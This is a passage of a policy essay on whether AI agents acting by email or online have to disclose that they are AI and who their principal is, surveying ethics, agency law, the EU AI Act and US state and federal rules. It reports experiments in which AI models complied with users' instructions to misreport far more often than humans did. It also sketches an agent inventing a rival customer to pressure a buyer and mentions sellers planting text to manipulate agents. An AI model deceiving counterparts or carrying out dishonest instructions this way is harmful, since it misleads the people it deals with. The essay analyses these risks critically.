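One possible protection is that a human agent may refuse to do something dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in 13 experiments, which they published in *Nature*. In the first study, 597 people privately watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported one and up to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine do it. The share who reported honestly, or set the machine to do so, depended heavily on how they gave their instructions:

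| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | about 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The dial seems to have made cheating easier because people could get a false report without asking for one.

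The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. In the die-rolling task, they did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. Across this task and a similar one about reporting income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced the AI models' compliance most. General reminders about honesty were less effective.

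Suppose Keller wants to tell the bakeries, falsely, that another customer is about to take the factory's spare capacity. A junior colleague might refuse to write that, but an AI agent might well comply. A buyer who thinks a person is writing may assume that somebody had the chance to object. If so, concealing the agent keeps the buyer from knowing that this safeguard has been lost.

This is an inference, because the experiments tested delegation, not concealment. Köbis and colleagues did not mislead any recipient about the use of AI, and the safeguard disappears when Keller delegates, whether or not she tells the buyer. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by late 2026, so current agents may refuse more or less often. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites contrary evidence from an experiment in which people bargained more fairly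 through an agent they had programmed than they did in person.

Recipients also lose the chance to ask for a human. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. Patients don't learn that software classified their X-ray, and they have no formal way to get a clinician to check the result. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may go home with untreated tuberculosis. Premise 2 fits this case better than Keller's, because the bakeries' buyer is a professional who expects the other side to bargain hard, while the patient has good reason to rely on the result.

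Supervisors can't limit an agent they don't know about, so if Keller set hers up without asking, her employer can't restrict what it may promise. Knowing about it might not be enough either. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring may not work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Organisations may also have their own reasons for secrecy. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) write that companies defend secret decision systems by citing trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system, and that these claims can hide choices made for the company's own benefit.

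When an AI agent is concealed, courts mostly lose evidence. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. The agent's log could record exactly what Keller asked for, but a buyer who never suspects an AI won't request the log.

### What disclosure restores, and what it costs

Premise 3 is the weakest of the four. If the emails included the line "An AI assistant helped with this message", the buyer could ask to speak to Keller, but would not know what she had told the agent or whether she had read any of its emails. A Tanzanian patient who learns that software read the X-ray gains little if no clinician is available to check the reading. Brown and Yamoah therefore combine disclosure with a right to human review and an explanation that patients can understand.

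Disclosure can also backfire. The Incidental Economist mentions studies in which doctors who disclosed their financial ties gained their patients' trust. Patients seem to have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty when it was meant as a reason for caution.

Cofone and Strandburg's partial solution is to give different audiences different information. In Keller's case, the buyer could receive a short notice, her employer the agent's instructions and limits, and a court the full log. Premise 3 is much more plausible for this arrangement than for a label alone. It is also more plausible for principal disclosure, because once the five packaging companies know which client the anonymous purchasing assistant works for, they can immediately check whether that client is a competitor and whether it pays its bills.

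On premise 4, the economic games suggest that disclosing AI use reduces players' earnings. In an earlier version of the same study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) estimated that average expected earnings fell by 6% when players knew that ChatGPT was deciding. They found no such loss when players were unsure. Taken alone, these results are an argument for concealing AI use.

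But ChatGPT could only choose among the moves that each game allowed, and it could not mislead anyone over the course of twenty emails. The games therefore leave out most of the deception that disclosure is supposed to prevent, though they do show that honest users can lose others' trust by disclosing. Secrecy seems to matter less to the decision to delegate, since 38% of players delegated when their partner would know and 41% when their partner would not.

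### Objections to carrying the rules over

A ghostwriter usually serves a hidden interest, whereas an AI agent may serve only its user. Pattison and colleagues similarly argue that a person who borrows someone's website subscription gets something for free, but an AI agent gains nothing for itself from what it reads. If that is right, Keller's emails differ in an important way from the glyphosate review, because the bakeries know whose interests the emails serve.

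This objection is partly right, but an agent may serve interests other than its user's. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that the companies that train an agent, host it and develop the application all shape its behaviour along with the user. The Lisbon hotel's commission shows how a second interest can enter. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of Kolt's article, suggests requiring agents to tell their users about possible conflicts of interest. This would protect the traveller who uses the agent, but not outsiders like the bakeries. When the agent is loyal and the principal is known, the comparison with ghostwriting can't justify AI disclosure by itself. The case for disclosure then depends on the missing safeguard and the chance to ask for a human.

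Another objection is that a label will mean little once nearly everyone uses AI. If agents wrote 5% of business emails, a reliable label would raise a reader's estimate that an agent wrote a particular email from 5% to almost 100%, but if they wrote 95%, it would raise the estimate only from 95% to almost 100%. The FTC's test would lead to a similar result, because it doesn't require disclosure of a connection that the audience already expects.

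Agents are not that common yet, and people don't necessarily act on what they expect. In the games, players who didn't know who was deciding thought others were fairly likely to delegate, yet still treated their partners much like humans. Experience with ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce the reaction to it either. So general awareness is a poor substitute for being told. The objection is stronger against a vague label such as "made with AI", which would soon apply to almost everything, than against a notice that no person read the message before it was sent.

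Privacy is a more serious difficulty. A man with severe dyslexia may use an agent to write to his landlord, and a woman hiding from a violent former partner may use one to enquire about flats without giving her name. Pattison and colleagues propose that, where a user could lawfully visit a website anonymously, the agent should by default show only that someone has authorised it. This would spare the woman principal disclosure, but it wouldn't help the man, because AI disclosure might itself lead the landlord to guess at his disability. A rule could exempt help with a person's own words, and it should never require anyone to explain why they use an agent. The privacy objection also gets weaker as AI spreads and the previous objection gets stronger, because a label reveals almost nothing about any one tenant if most tenants use agents.

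In the United States, a duty to disclose also compels speech, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. The FCC's rules are justified partly by the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which doesn't apply to email. The law is still fairly favourable to disclosure rules for commercial messages. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertisements if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and is not too burdensome. A sentence saying that an AI is negotiating for a packaging company would probably qualify, though a court might treat a negotiation differently from an advertisement.

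Political and charitable messages have stronger protection. In *McIntyre* (1995), the Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, so a law requiring citizens to put their names on every political message from their agents would probably be struck down too. *Riley* (1988) suggests that a rule requiring agents to disclose that they are AI might survive. The Court barred North Carolina from requiring professional fundraisers to tell donors what share of past donations had reached the charities, but it indicated that the state could require them to disclose that they were professionals. "I am an AI" is a similarly short statement about who is speaking.

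### Hidden principals in agency law

Business law has long been more tolerant of secrecy than medical journals or the FTC. An agent may make a contract for a principal without revealing the principal's name, or even that there is one. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain the rules as they appear in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law:

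| What the other side knows | Legal term for the principal | Who is bound by the contract |
|---|---|---|
| That there is a principal, and who it is | Disclosed | The principal |
| That there is a principal, but not who it is | Unidentified | The principal and the agent |
| Nothing about a principal | Undisclosed | The principal and the agent |

Imagine a property developer wants six neighbouring plots and expects the owners to raise their prices if they hear of the plan. The developer hires a broker, Elena Marsh, to buy the plots in her own name. This is generally lawful, although an owner may be able to cancel if Marsh falsely denies acting for anyone and knows that the owner would have refused to deal with the developer. But if the developer doesn't pay, the owners can hold Marsh to the contracts. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) notes that the parties can agree otherwise.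 This default is fair because the owners thought they were dealing with Marsh and judged whether she could pay.

The rule also gives Marsh a reason to name the developer, since she is usually not bound by the contract if she does. The law therefore allows the secret but ensures that the owners can sue someone whose identity they know.

Now replace Marsh with an AI agent that writes to the owners as "E. Marsh". The developer runs the agent directly and stops paying. The default fails for several reasons:

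- The agent can't be liable. As Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* puts it, the agent is software and not a legal entity, so it can't enter into a contract either.
- The owners judged the reliability of a buyer who doesn't exist.
- Liability doesn't deter software. Desai and Riedl point out that agency law relies on agents who want to avoid penalties, and software has no such concern.

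A court could still attribute the contract to the developer, but the owners would have to find the developer first. The California statute that Baker McKenzie describes stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, but it too helps only after the victim has identified a defendant.

The owners could still sue Marsh's brokerage if it used the AI openly in its own name, because the brokerage would be the agent in the legal sense. They would have no known party to sue if no identifiable person or company stood between the software and the hidden principal. A legislature could fix this by requiring disclosure of the principal in that situation, or by requiring a named company to accept liability in the principal's place.

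Desai and Riedl prefer to build the requirement into the software. Online shops already receive orders from other programs through interfaces that set the terms, and a shop could refuse any order that doesn't identify the principal and the extent of the agent's authority. This could be more reliable than threatening a human agent with a lawsuit, because a program can't easily break such a rule. It would work much less well for email, because anyone can write to the owners of the six plots without going through such an interface.

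The doctrine supports disclosing only the principal, and the bakeries already know who that is, so agency law would not treat Keller's silence about the AI as concealing a principal.

### From spell-check to negotiation

Brown and Yamoah place medical AI on a scale from passive reference tools to systems whose output takes effect without human review, and observe that accountability usually follows whoever makes the decision. The same scale helps to sort ordinary uses of AI:

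| Use of AI | Would the recipient act differently? | What does concealment disable? | Does the comparison with hidden authorship hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spell-checker corrects Keller's email | Hardly ever | Nothing | No |
| An AI drafts an email, and Keller checks and rewrites it before sending | Sometimes | Little, because she has decided what to say | Weakly; it resembles help from a medical writer |
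| An AI negotiates for nine days under Keller's name | Probably | The chance to ask for Keller, and awareness that no person may have objected to a lie | Largely, for AI disclosure |
| An AI asks for prices without naming its client | Very probably | The chance to check whose interest it serves and whom to sue | Closely, for principal disclosure |

The second row depends on the kind of message. A buyer who wants a delivery date won't care who drafted the reply, but someone who receives a letter of condolence or a personal reference might care a great deal, because its value depends partly on the sender's own effort or judgement.

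The rows also describe uses rather than products. Keller could carefully rewrite her agent's first three emails and then, when the negotiation became tedious, let the agent send the other seventeen on its own. The case for telling the buyer about the AI would become much stronger at the fourth email, although the software and the signature would be the same.

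## What the law now requires AI agents to reveal

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required AI systems that deal directly with people to identify themselves as AI. The United States has no such general rule. A few states require disclosure in particular settings, mostly sales to consumers, and a bill in the Senate would regulate agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. Only the European rules call for telling the person on the other side both that they are dealing with an AI and who its principal is, and the guidance to name the principal appears only in non-binding guidelines.

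| Rule | Trigger | Who bears the duty | What they must reveal | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system interacts directly with a person, unless this is obvious | The provider | That it is an AI; for agents, the guidelines add the principal | By the first interaction | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's bot law (2019) | Someone uses a bot online to deceive a person into a purchase, sale or vote | Whoever uses the bot | That it is a bot | No fixed time | $2,500 per violation, under another statute |
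| Utah's AI law (amended 2025) | A consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with an AI | The business | That it is an AI | When asked | $2,500 per violation |
| California's AB 1609 (from 1 January 2027) | A customer service chatbot would probably mislead a reasonable person | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | That it is an AI | No fixed time | $5,000, then $10,000 per violation |
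| AI AGENT Act (a bill) | An agent acts for a user on a large online platform | The agent's provider | That a user has authorised the agent | When the agent seeks access | FTC civil penalties, counted per affected user |

### Which exchanges the European rule covers

Article 50(1) of the AI Act binds providers. They must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) came out on 20 July, thirteen days before the duty took effect. A shorter question-and-answer page, the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

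1. The system is an AI system. An old-fashioned out-of-office reply is not.
2. It can hold a genuine two-way exchange. A spam filter can't.
3. The AI itself communicates with the person. If a customer service employee uses AI to help with her own answers, the exchange is not direct.
4. The other side is a natural person, which includes someone acting for a company.

Under the first condition, companies do not have to label simple automatic order confirmations. The fourth extends the labelling requirement to business correspondence. Paragraph 31 of the guidelines deals specifically with agents, and its examples include managing correspondence and negotiating contracts.

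A provider often can't predict whom its agent will meet. Under the guidelines, it should then design and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is "reasonably likely" to interact with a person. Suppose a shopper's agent orders a kettle. Nobody is likely to read the shop's checkout form as the agent fills it in, so there is no one to notify. If the agent then emails the shop about a missing lid, an employee may well answer, so the email needs a label. An address like "help@" doesn't show whether a person or a program reads the messages. A cautious provider will have the agent label every email, since an unnecessary label does little harm and a missing one could lead to a fine.

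The duty protects people, not websites, so it would do little for Amazon in its dispute with Perplexity.

The guidelines also exclude background exchanges between AI systems when no person is meant to receive the output. If the bakeries had also used an agent to answer Keller's, the two agents could have negotiated without disclosing anything, at least until one of them wrote something for a person to read. This exclusion is sensible today because a program has no trust that could be damaged, but it will matter more as companies on both sides of a deal use agents. The Commission partly addresses this by saying that an agent should identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, including when it relies on another AI's output.

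### When the AI is obvious

A provider doesn't have to disclose what is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The standard comes from European consumer law. To apply it, the provider first identifies everyone likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience, and then judges how alert the average person in that whole group would be.

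The Commission interprets the exception very narrowly, requiring that there be "almost no doubt left" that the other side is an AI. A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers qualifies. A system open to the general public does not qualify if that public includes people, such as children or the elderly, to whom the AI would be less obvious.

General awareness that agents exist does not count either, because people can know that agents exist and still not recognise one that writes to them. In this respect the European rule is more durable than the FTC's test for endorsements, which depends on what the audience expects. The economic games that Dvorak and colleagues ran support the Commission's view.

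The other exception covers AI authorised by law to detect or prosecute crime, such as an undercover agent. It does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes.

### What a sufficient notice looks like

Providers can choose the form of the notice. An email from an agent could carry a label at the top, and a voice assistant could introduce itself as AI at the start of a call. The European Commission considers the following insufficient on their own:

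- a clause in the terms and conditions or the product documentation;
- metadata or a watermark that the person can't see;
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant";
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs".

This list rules out many of the easy ways to comply. The agent that asks five packaging companies for prices might not comply by calling itself an "automated purchasing assistant", since neither "automated" nor "assistant" clearly means AI. A line such as "An AI assistant helped with this message" is worse, because the recipient has to learn that the counterpart is not human, and this line implies that a person wrote the rest. The phrase "editorial assistance" in a medical journal misleads in much the same way.

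One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but each new person must get their own. If the bakeries' buyer brought in the finance director halfway through the negotiation, the agent would have to identify itself again. The guidelines also call for reminders in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, and where people need to keep control of what an agent does. An agent must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks. If the buyer had written "Is this really you, Ruth?", the agent would have had to reply that it was an AI.

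### On whose behalf

Paragraph 31 also requires agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission wants people to be able to see who delegated the authority and who is accountable for the result. Of the rules discussed here, this one most clearly requires agents to disclose whom they act for, but its legal basis is weak.

Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines say a notice must disclose that the counterpart is not human, but they don't say it must disclose a principal, and the question-and-answer page doesn't mention principals either. The guidelines also state that they are non-binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider fined solely for failing to reveal a principal could argue that the Commission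 had added a duty the legislature didn't enact. American broadcasters won a similar argument in 2022, after the FCC told stations to check sources that Congress hadn't listed. Most large providers will probably follow the guidelines anyway, because the authorities that can fine them will be reading them too.

Compliance will be awkward, because the provider has to arrange for the disclosure but only the user knows who the agent is acting for. When Keller connects her mailbox, the provider may see her name, her employer's name or just a payment card. A sales agency running the agent for several clients would have to enter the right client each time. The guidelines suggest credentials that others can verify, but only as far as feasible, and don't specify what a provider must do if a user enters a false name. The sponsorship rules for broadcasters handle this better, since they require the people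 who made the deal to report it.

Paragraph 31 has no exception for principals with a good reason to stay anonymous. Read literally, it would require an agent acting for a woman hiding from a violent former partner to give her name to every landlord it contacts. Paragraph 31 would need an exception like the one Pattison and colleagues propose for lawful anonymous browsing.

The paragraph also holds AI agents to a stricter standard than human ones. Elena Marsh, the broker buying six plots of land, can usually keep the developer's name secret, but an AI agent doing the same job in Europe would have to reveal it. The difference is defensible because Marsh is liable on the contracts and software can't be. However, a developer who wants secrecy could avoid the rule by returning to human brokers.

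### What the rule leaves to deployers

Putting the duty on providers is much more practical because there are far fewer providers than users, and a provider can change every copy of an agent at once. The rule also covers cases that a duty on deployers would not. An agent that haggles with a family over their used car must identify itself, even though its user has no duty to the family under the Act.

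Under Article 50, deployers have separate duties that hardly affect ordinary correspondence. They must tell people when they are subject to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Such text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

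Suppose the agent's provider adds the label "This email was written by an AI agent", and Keller tells the agent to delete it and sign "Ruth". Article 50 doesn't clearly forbid her employer to do this. The Commission instead holds the provider responsible for keeping people informed for as long as the system is in use, whoever the deployer is. Providers therefore have a good reason to make the label hard to switch off, but that can't stop Keller from copying the text into her own email, and the provider may never know that she did.

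A company can also become a provider. The packaging company would have to meet the Article 50(1) duty if it developed an agent in-house and used it under its own name, or if it retrained a bought system on new data and put it into service under its own name. A business that buys a finished agent and uses it without modification remains only a deployer. Many businesses are in between, because they write instructions for an agent on someone else's platform and connect it to their own tools. The guidelines don't make clear who the provider is in that case, which matters because business platforms generally leave the decision about disclosure to the customer.

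National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office covers agents whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies.

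Agents already on the market also had to comply from 2 August, because the grace period to 2 December covered only the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output. Most agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had no documented default for disclosing AI use. Those that people in the EU can use to write to others should now have one. The duty has applied for only four months, which is too short a time to judge its enforcement.

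### California's bot law

California acted much earlier but set the bar for a violation very high. Since July 2019 it has been unlawful to use a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only under further conditions. The wording in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* requires a prosecutor to prove three linked intentions:

1. The user meant to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity.
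2. The purpose was to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
3. The aim of the deception was to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

A bot that poses as a human breaks no rule if its claims about the product are true. The FTC takes nearly the opposite view of endorsements that are truthful but hide a payment. Someone who uses a bot can also avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it is a bot, and has no duty to reveal whom the bot acts for.

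The definitions narrow the law further. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". "Online" means on a public-facing website or application. The legislature was clearly thinking of fake accounts on social networks. An agent that shares an account with a human user and sends half the messages would probably fall outside the definition of a bot.

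Enforcement is just as limited. *I Am Robot* (2019), by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that private citizens cannot sue under the law, but the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's separate unfair competition statute. According to Epiq, a legal services company, the legislature dropped provisions that would have required organisations to let users report bots, investigate reports within 72 hours and send the details to the attorney general. The law therefore bans concealment but provides no system for detecting it. It has produced no well-known case in more than seven years.

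The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have strengthened the state's bot law by simplifying the disclosure duty and letting the attorney general and local prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation directly under that law. Its author argued, in an analysis for the California State Assembly, that chatbots were becoming harder to detect and that people have a right to know whether they are dealing with one. The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee shelved it on 29 August 2025, as LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records.

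### Disclosure on request, and the right to a human

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, amended in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it when the consumer clearly and unambiguously asks. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions, for example when the AI collects health data and gives advice that someone might rely on for an important decision. The state's consumer protection division can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation.

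This rule is easy to follow and forbids the worst conduct, lying to someone who has asked a direct question. But it does not protect the people an agent deceives most successfully, because they will not think to ask.

California enacted its newest law, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026 (final text in CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). It bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, and requires them to disclose clearly that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. No one has to prove an intent to deceive, which makes the law much easier to enforce than the bot law.

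These businesses must also let customers ask for a human during regular business hours. They must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. The 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. An earlier version of the bill would have set the limit at five minutes and covered chatbots at businesses of any size. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the transfer to a human into their products, so some smaller businesses may offer it too.

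AB 1609 resembles what Brown and Yamoah recommend for medical AI because it combines the label with access to a person. It also shares their concern with people who have little bargaining power, but it protects almost no one else. The law defines a "customer" as a natural person whose account address is in California. It exempts channels reserved for business-to-business communication and hospitals' communications about health care, where a patient might want a human most. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. A single fine would be trivial for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, so the amount matters only if prosecutors count each customer as a separate violation.

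### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed federal rules for AI agents that act on consumers' behalf. He released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire.

The bill is mainly about competition. It would stop large platforms from shutting out agents that their customers choose, and in exchange it would regulate those agents. The draft, Senator Mark Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Access would work like this:

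1. The agent's provider registers with the FTC, which can accept the provider's own declaration at first. The FTC or an independent certification body then has 180 days to evaluate it.
2. The user authorises the agent, for a limited range of tasks and with the option to revoke the authority.
3. The agent asks the platform for access through a special interface, and the platform can verify that a user authorised the request.
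4. The agent keeps real-time records of what it does and shows them to the user on request.
5. The platform can refuse an agent if its provider hasn't registered, if it repeatedly facilitates fraud or if the user has revoked the authority.

*Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the third step as showing third-party websites that an agent has valid authorisation. The websites would learn both that software is acting and on whose behalf. The draft leaves the method to the FTC and technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

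The draft also imposes a duty of loyalty. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. Users can't waive these protections, even by agreeing to terms of service. This protects the traveller whose agent earns €12 from a Lisbon hotel more than disclosure would, because a notice would not excuse a disloyal recommendation. The draft still allows commissions from affiliate links as long as the agent hasn't put its own interests above the consumer's, according to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office.

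A violation would count as a breach of an FTC trade rule, so the agency could seek fines for a first offence. It would have to treat each affected user as a separate violation, so at the current maximum fine, a provider that wronged 10,000 users could in theory owe more than $530 million.

Critics doubt that anyone could enforce the duty of loyalty. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) argues that reliable records of what an agent did and why are not yet possible, and that harm from several interacting agents may be impossible to trace to one of them. The draft requires only records of actions, which are easier to keep, but exposing disloyalty would require records of the reasons. A log can show that the agent booked the Lisbon hotel but not whether it would have done so without the €12. Goodman also points out that an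 agent's honest mistake about what its user wants could be hard to distinguish from self-dealing. She thinks the bill is premature, but not fatally so, provided that the government has the capacity to push the technology forward.

She is less sure about that capacity. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. The FTC would decide which agents may register, and a politically dependent FTC might use this power to help or punish particular companies. Independent certification would only partly reduce the risk, because the FTC would also choose the certifiers.

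Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill doesn't settle when an agent's action legally binds the user, or who bears the loss if the agent makes a mistake. For example, a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" may get a much more expensive one than they had in mind. Sellers may also plant text on their pages to manipulate agents. The bill also doesn't cover an agent that controls the user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user, which is how Perplexity's agent allegedly worked. Unless platforms become good at detecting such an agent, there is little reason to register it and have it use the special interface.

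A more basic limitation is that the bill protects the agent's user and the platform, not the people the agent contacts. Someone selling a bicycle on a large marketplace has no right to be told that an offer was written by software. The records go to the user, who can direct the agent to delete them. If the agent lied to the seller, the user who benefited could have the evidence erased.

### Keller's emails in Antwerp and Sacramento

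If the bakeries' buyer works in Antwerp, the agent's first email should have carried a clear AI label. The agent exchanged emails with a natural person, and it doesn't matter that the buyer was acting for a company or that the provider may be American. The signature "Ruth" made it far from obvious that the sender was an AI. Keller skimmed only the final draft, so she can't claim to have properly reviewed the emails and sent them as the main correspondent. The first email didn't need a separate line identifying the principal, because the address and signature already named the packaging company.

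The provider would be responsible for the missing label. The packaging company, which chose to use the agent and gained from the lack of disclosure, would probably not have violated Article 50 unless it had built the agent itself. The buyer could complain to a market surveillance authority, but a fine on the provider would not reopen the contract.

Suppose the buyer works in Sacramento. California's bot law would almost certainly not apply, for three independent reasons. A private mailbox is not a public-facing website or application. If Keller also writes from it herself, the account may not be a bot. And unless the agent lied in the emails about the price, the capacity or something else, nobody intended to deceive the buyer about what the emails said. AB 1609 would not help either, since the buyer isn't a consumer.

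Changing the facts changes the two answers in different ways:

| What happens | EU rule | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|
| Keller carefully reads, corrects and sends every email herself | No duty | No duty |
| The agent negotiates from its own account on a public trading site and invents a rival customer to hurry the buyer | The agent must disclose that it is an AI | Probably unlawful, unless the account discloses that it is a bot |
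| An "automated purchasing assistant" emails five companies for prices without naming its client | It needs a clearer label and, under the guidelines, the client's name | Probably no duty, and never a duty to name the client |
| The bakeries' own agent answers Keller's, and no person is meant to read the exchange | No duty | Probably no duty, since no person is deceived |

In the second row, the bot law would cover the packaging company, which the European rule does not, because the bot law applies to whoever uses the bot. A prosecutor could pursue the company, although the $2,500 penalty might be less than the company earned from the lie.

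## When human review should replace disclosure

A notice about an AI may seem pointless if a person has checked its work and takes responsibility for it. Part of the case for telling the bakeries' buyer about Keller's agent was that perhaps nobody had the chance to object to a lie, and that the buyer couldn't ask for a human. If Keller had read, corrected and sent every email herself, the buyer would have had both protections without a label. European law accepts this argument under certain conditions, but medical editors don't.

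Human review can replace only the disclosure that AI was used. Companies that receive an anonymous request for prices still don't know who the client is, no matter how carefully an employee checked the request.

### The European exceptions

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission describes separate conditions for messages and for published text, and is much more exact about published text.

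| | Messages to a person | Published text on matters of public interest |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs of the guidelines | 30 | 133 to 138 |
| Who must otherwise disclose | The provider | The deployer |
| Checking | A human has "properly reviewed" the output | A human has reviewed the substance, or a responsible editor has controlled it |
| Responsibility | The human sends it as the main correspondent | A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, with public contact details |
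| AI changes after the check | No separate rule | Any substantive change voids the exception |

If a conversation mixes AI replies with human ones, the provider must ensure disclosure for each AI reply that no human has properly reviewed and sent, even if an employee could have stepped in. The Commission doesn't define "properly".

For published text, it does define review. One or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Alternatively, an editor must exercise real control, with the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated checks, "cursory editorial approval" and an editorial policy that is not applied in practice do not count as review. A website does not meet the definition if a second AI edits its articles and a human then corrects only the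 grammar, but a translation does if a human has reviewed it.

One of the Commission's examples is looser than its definition. AI-written public safety warnings qualify if a public official approves them before they go out, but the example doesn't specify how closely the official must read them.

Whoever holds editorial responsibility, whether an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company, must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. Readers should be able to easily find the name and contact details of the person, organisation or function responsible, so that they can complain even if they never learn that an AI wrote the text.

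Under paragraph 136, an AI can't make substantive changes after the editor has signed off. If an AI shortens an approved article for the website and changes its meaning, the publisher has to label the new version or, presumably, have someone review it again.

Publishers may cite professional standards or an approved code of practice as evidence of review. Paragraphs 133 to 138 do not require them to record who read which text, so they can easily claim the exception, and a false claim would be hard to disprove.

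### Two hundred messages in twenty minutes

In another invented case, Tom Brandt answers complaints at the packaging company. An AI agent drafts the replies and holds each one until he approves it. One Monday he approves 200 replies in 20 minutes, an average of six seconds each.

The replies average 120 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, Brandt would need 30 seconds to read one and 100 minutes to read them all. Comparing each reply with the customer's order would take another 30 seconds, bringing the total to three hours and 20 minutes. In six seconds he can read about 24 words, roughly the greeting and the first sentence.

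This is nominal review, in which a human approves AI work without really examining its substance. It would not satisfy paragraph 30, so Brandt's European customers should see an AI label.

The average could hide some real review. Brandt may have spent 40 seconds on each of 20 replies that offered refunds, and two seconds on each of 180 that gave delivery dates. That would be a sensible use of his time, but the European exception applies to each message separately, so only the 20 refund replies could go out without a label.

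Brandt resembles the professor who changes a few words in an agency's article and signs it as a guest author. In one respect, Brandt's customers are worse off than the professor's readers. The agency's writer and the company's statistician knew what was in the article, even if the professor didn't, but perhaps nobody at the packaging company knows what promises Brandt's replies contain. Brandt is also less to blame than the professor if his employer expects 200 approvals before the first coffee break.

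Several kinds of evidence could help to separate real review from nominal review:

| Evidence | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each message, relative to its length | Whether Brandt could have read it | He may leave a message open while doing something else |
| Order records he opened | Whether he could have checked the facts | He may open a record without reading it |
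| Corrections and rejections | Whether he ever disagreed with the agent | Good drafts need few corrections |
| Errors the company planted in the drafts | What share of errors he catches | He may read more carefully if he expects a test |
| His answers to questions about a reply | Whether he understood it and can defend it | He may have forgotten it, or worked out the answer afterwards |

A record of no corrections can be evidence that a reviewer is missing errors. If the company knows that one in 20 of the agent's drafts contains an error, and the errors occur independently, it can expect about ten flawed drafts in a batch of 200. The chance that the batch has none is less than one in 20,000, so if Brandt corrected nothing, he almost certainly let errors through.

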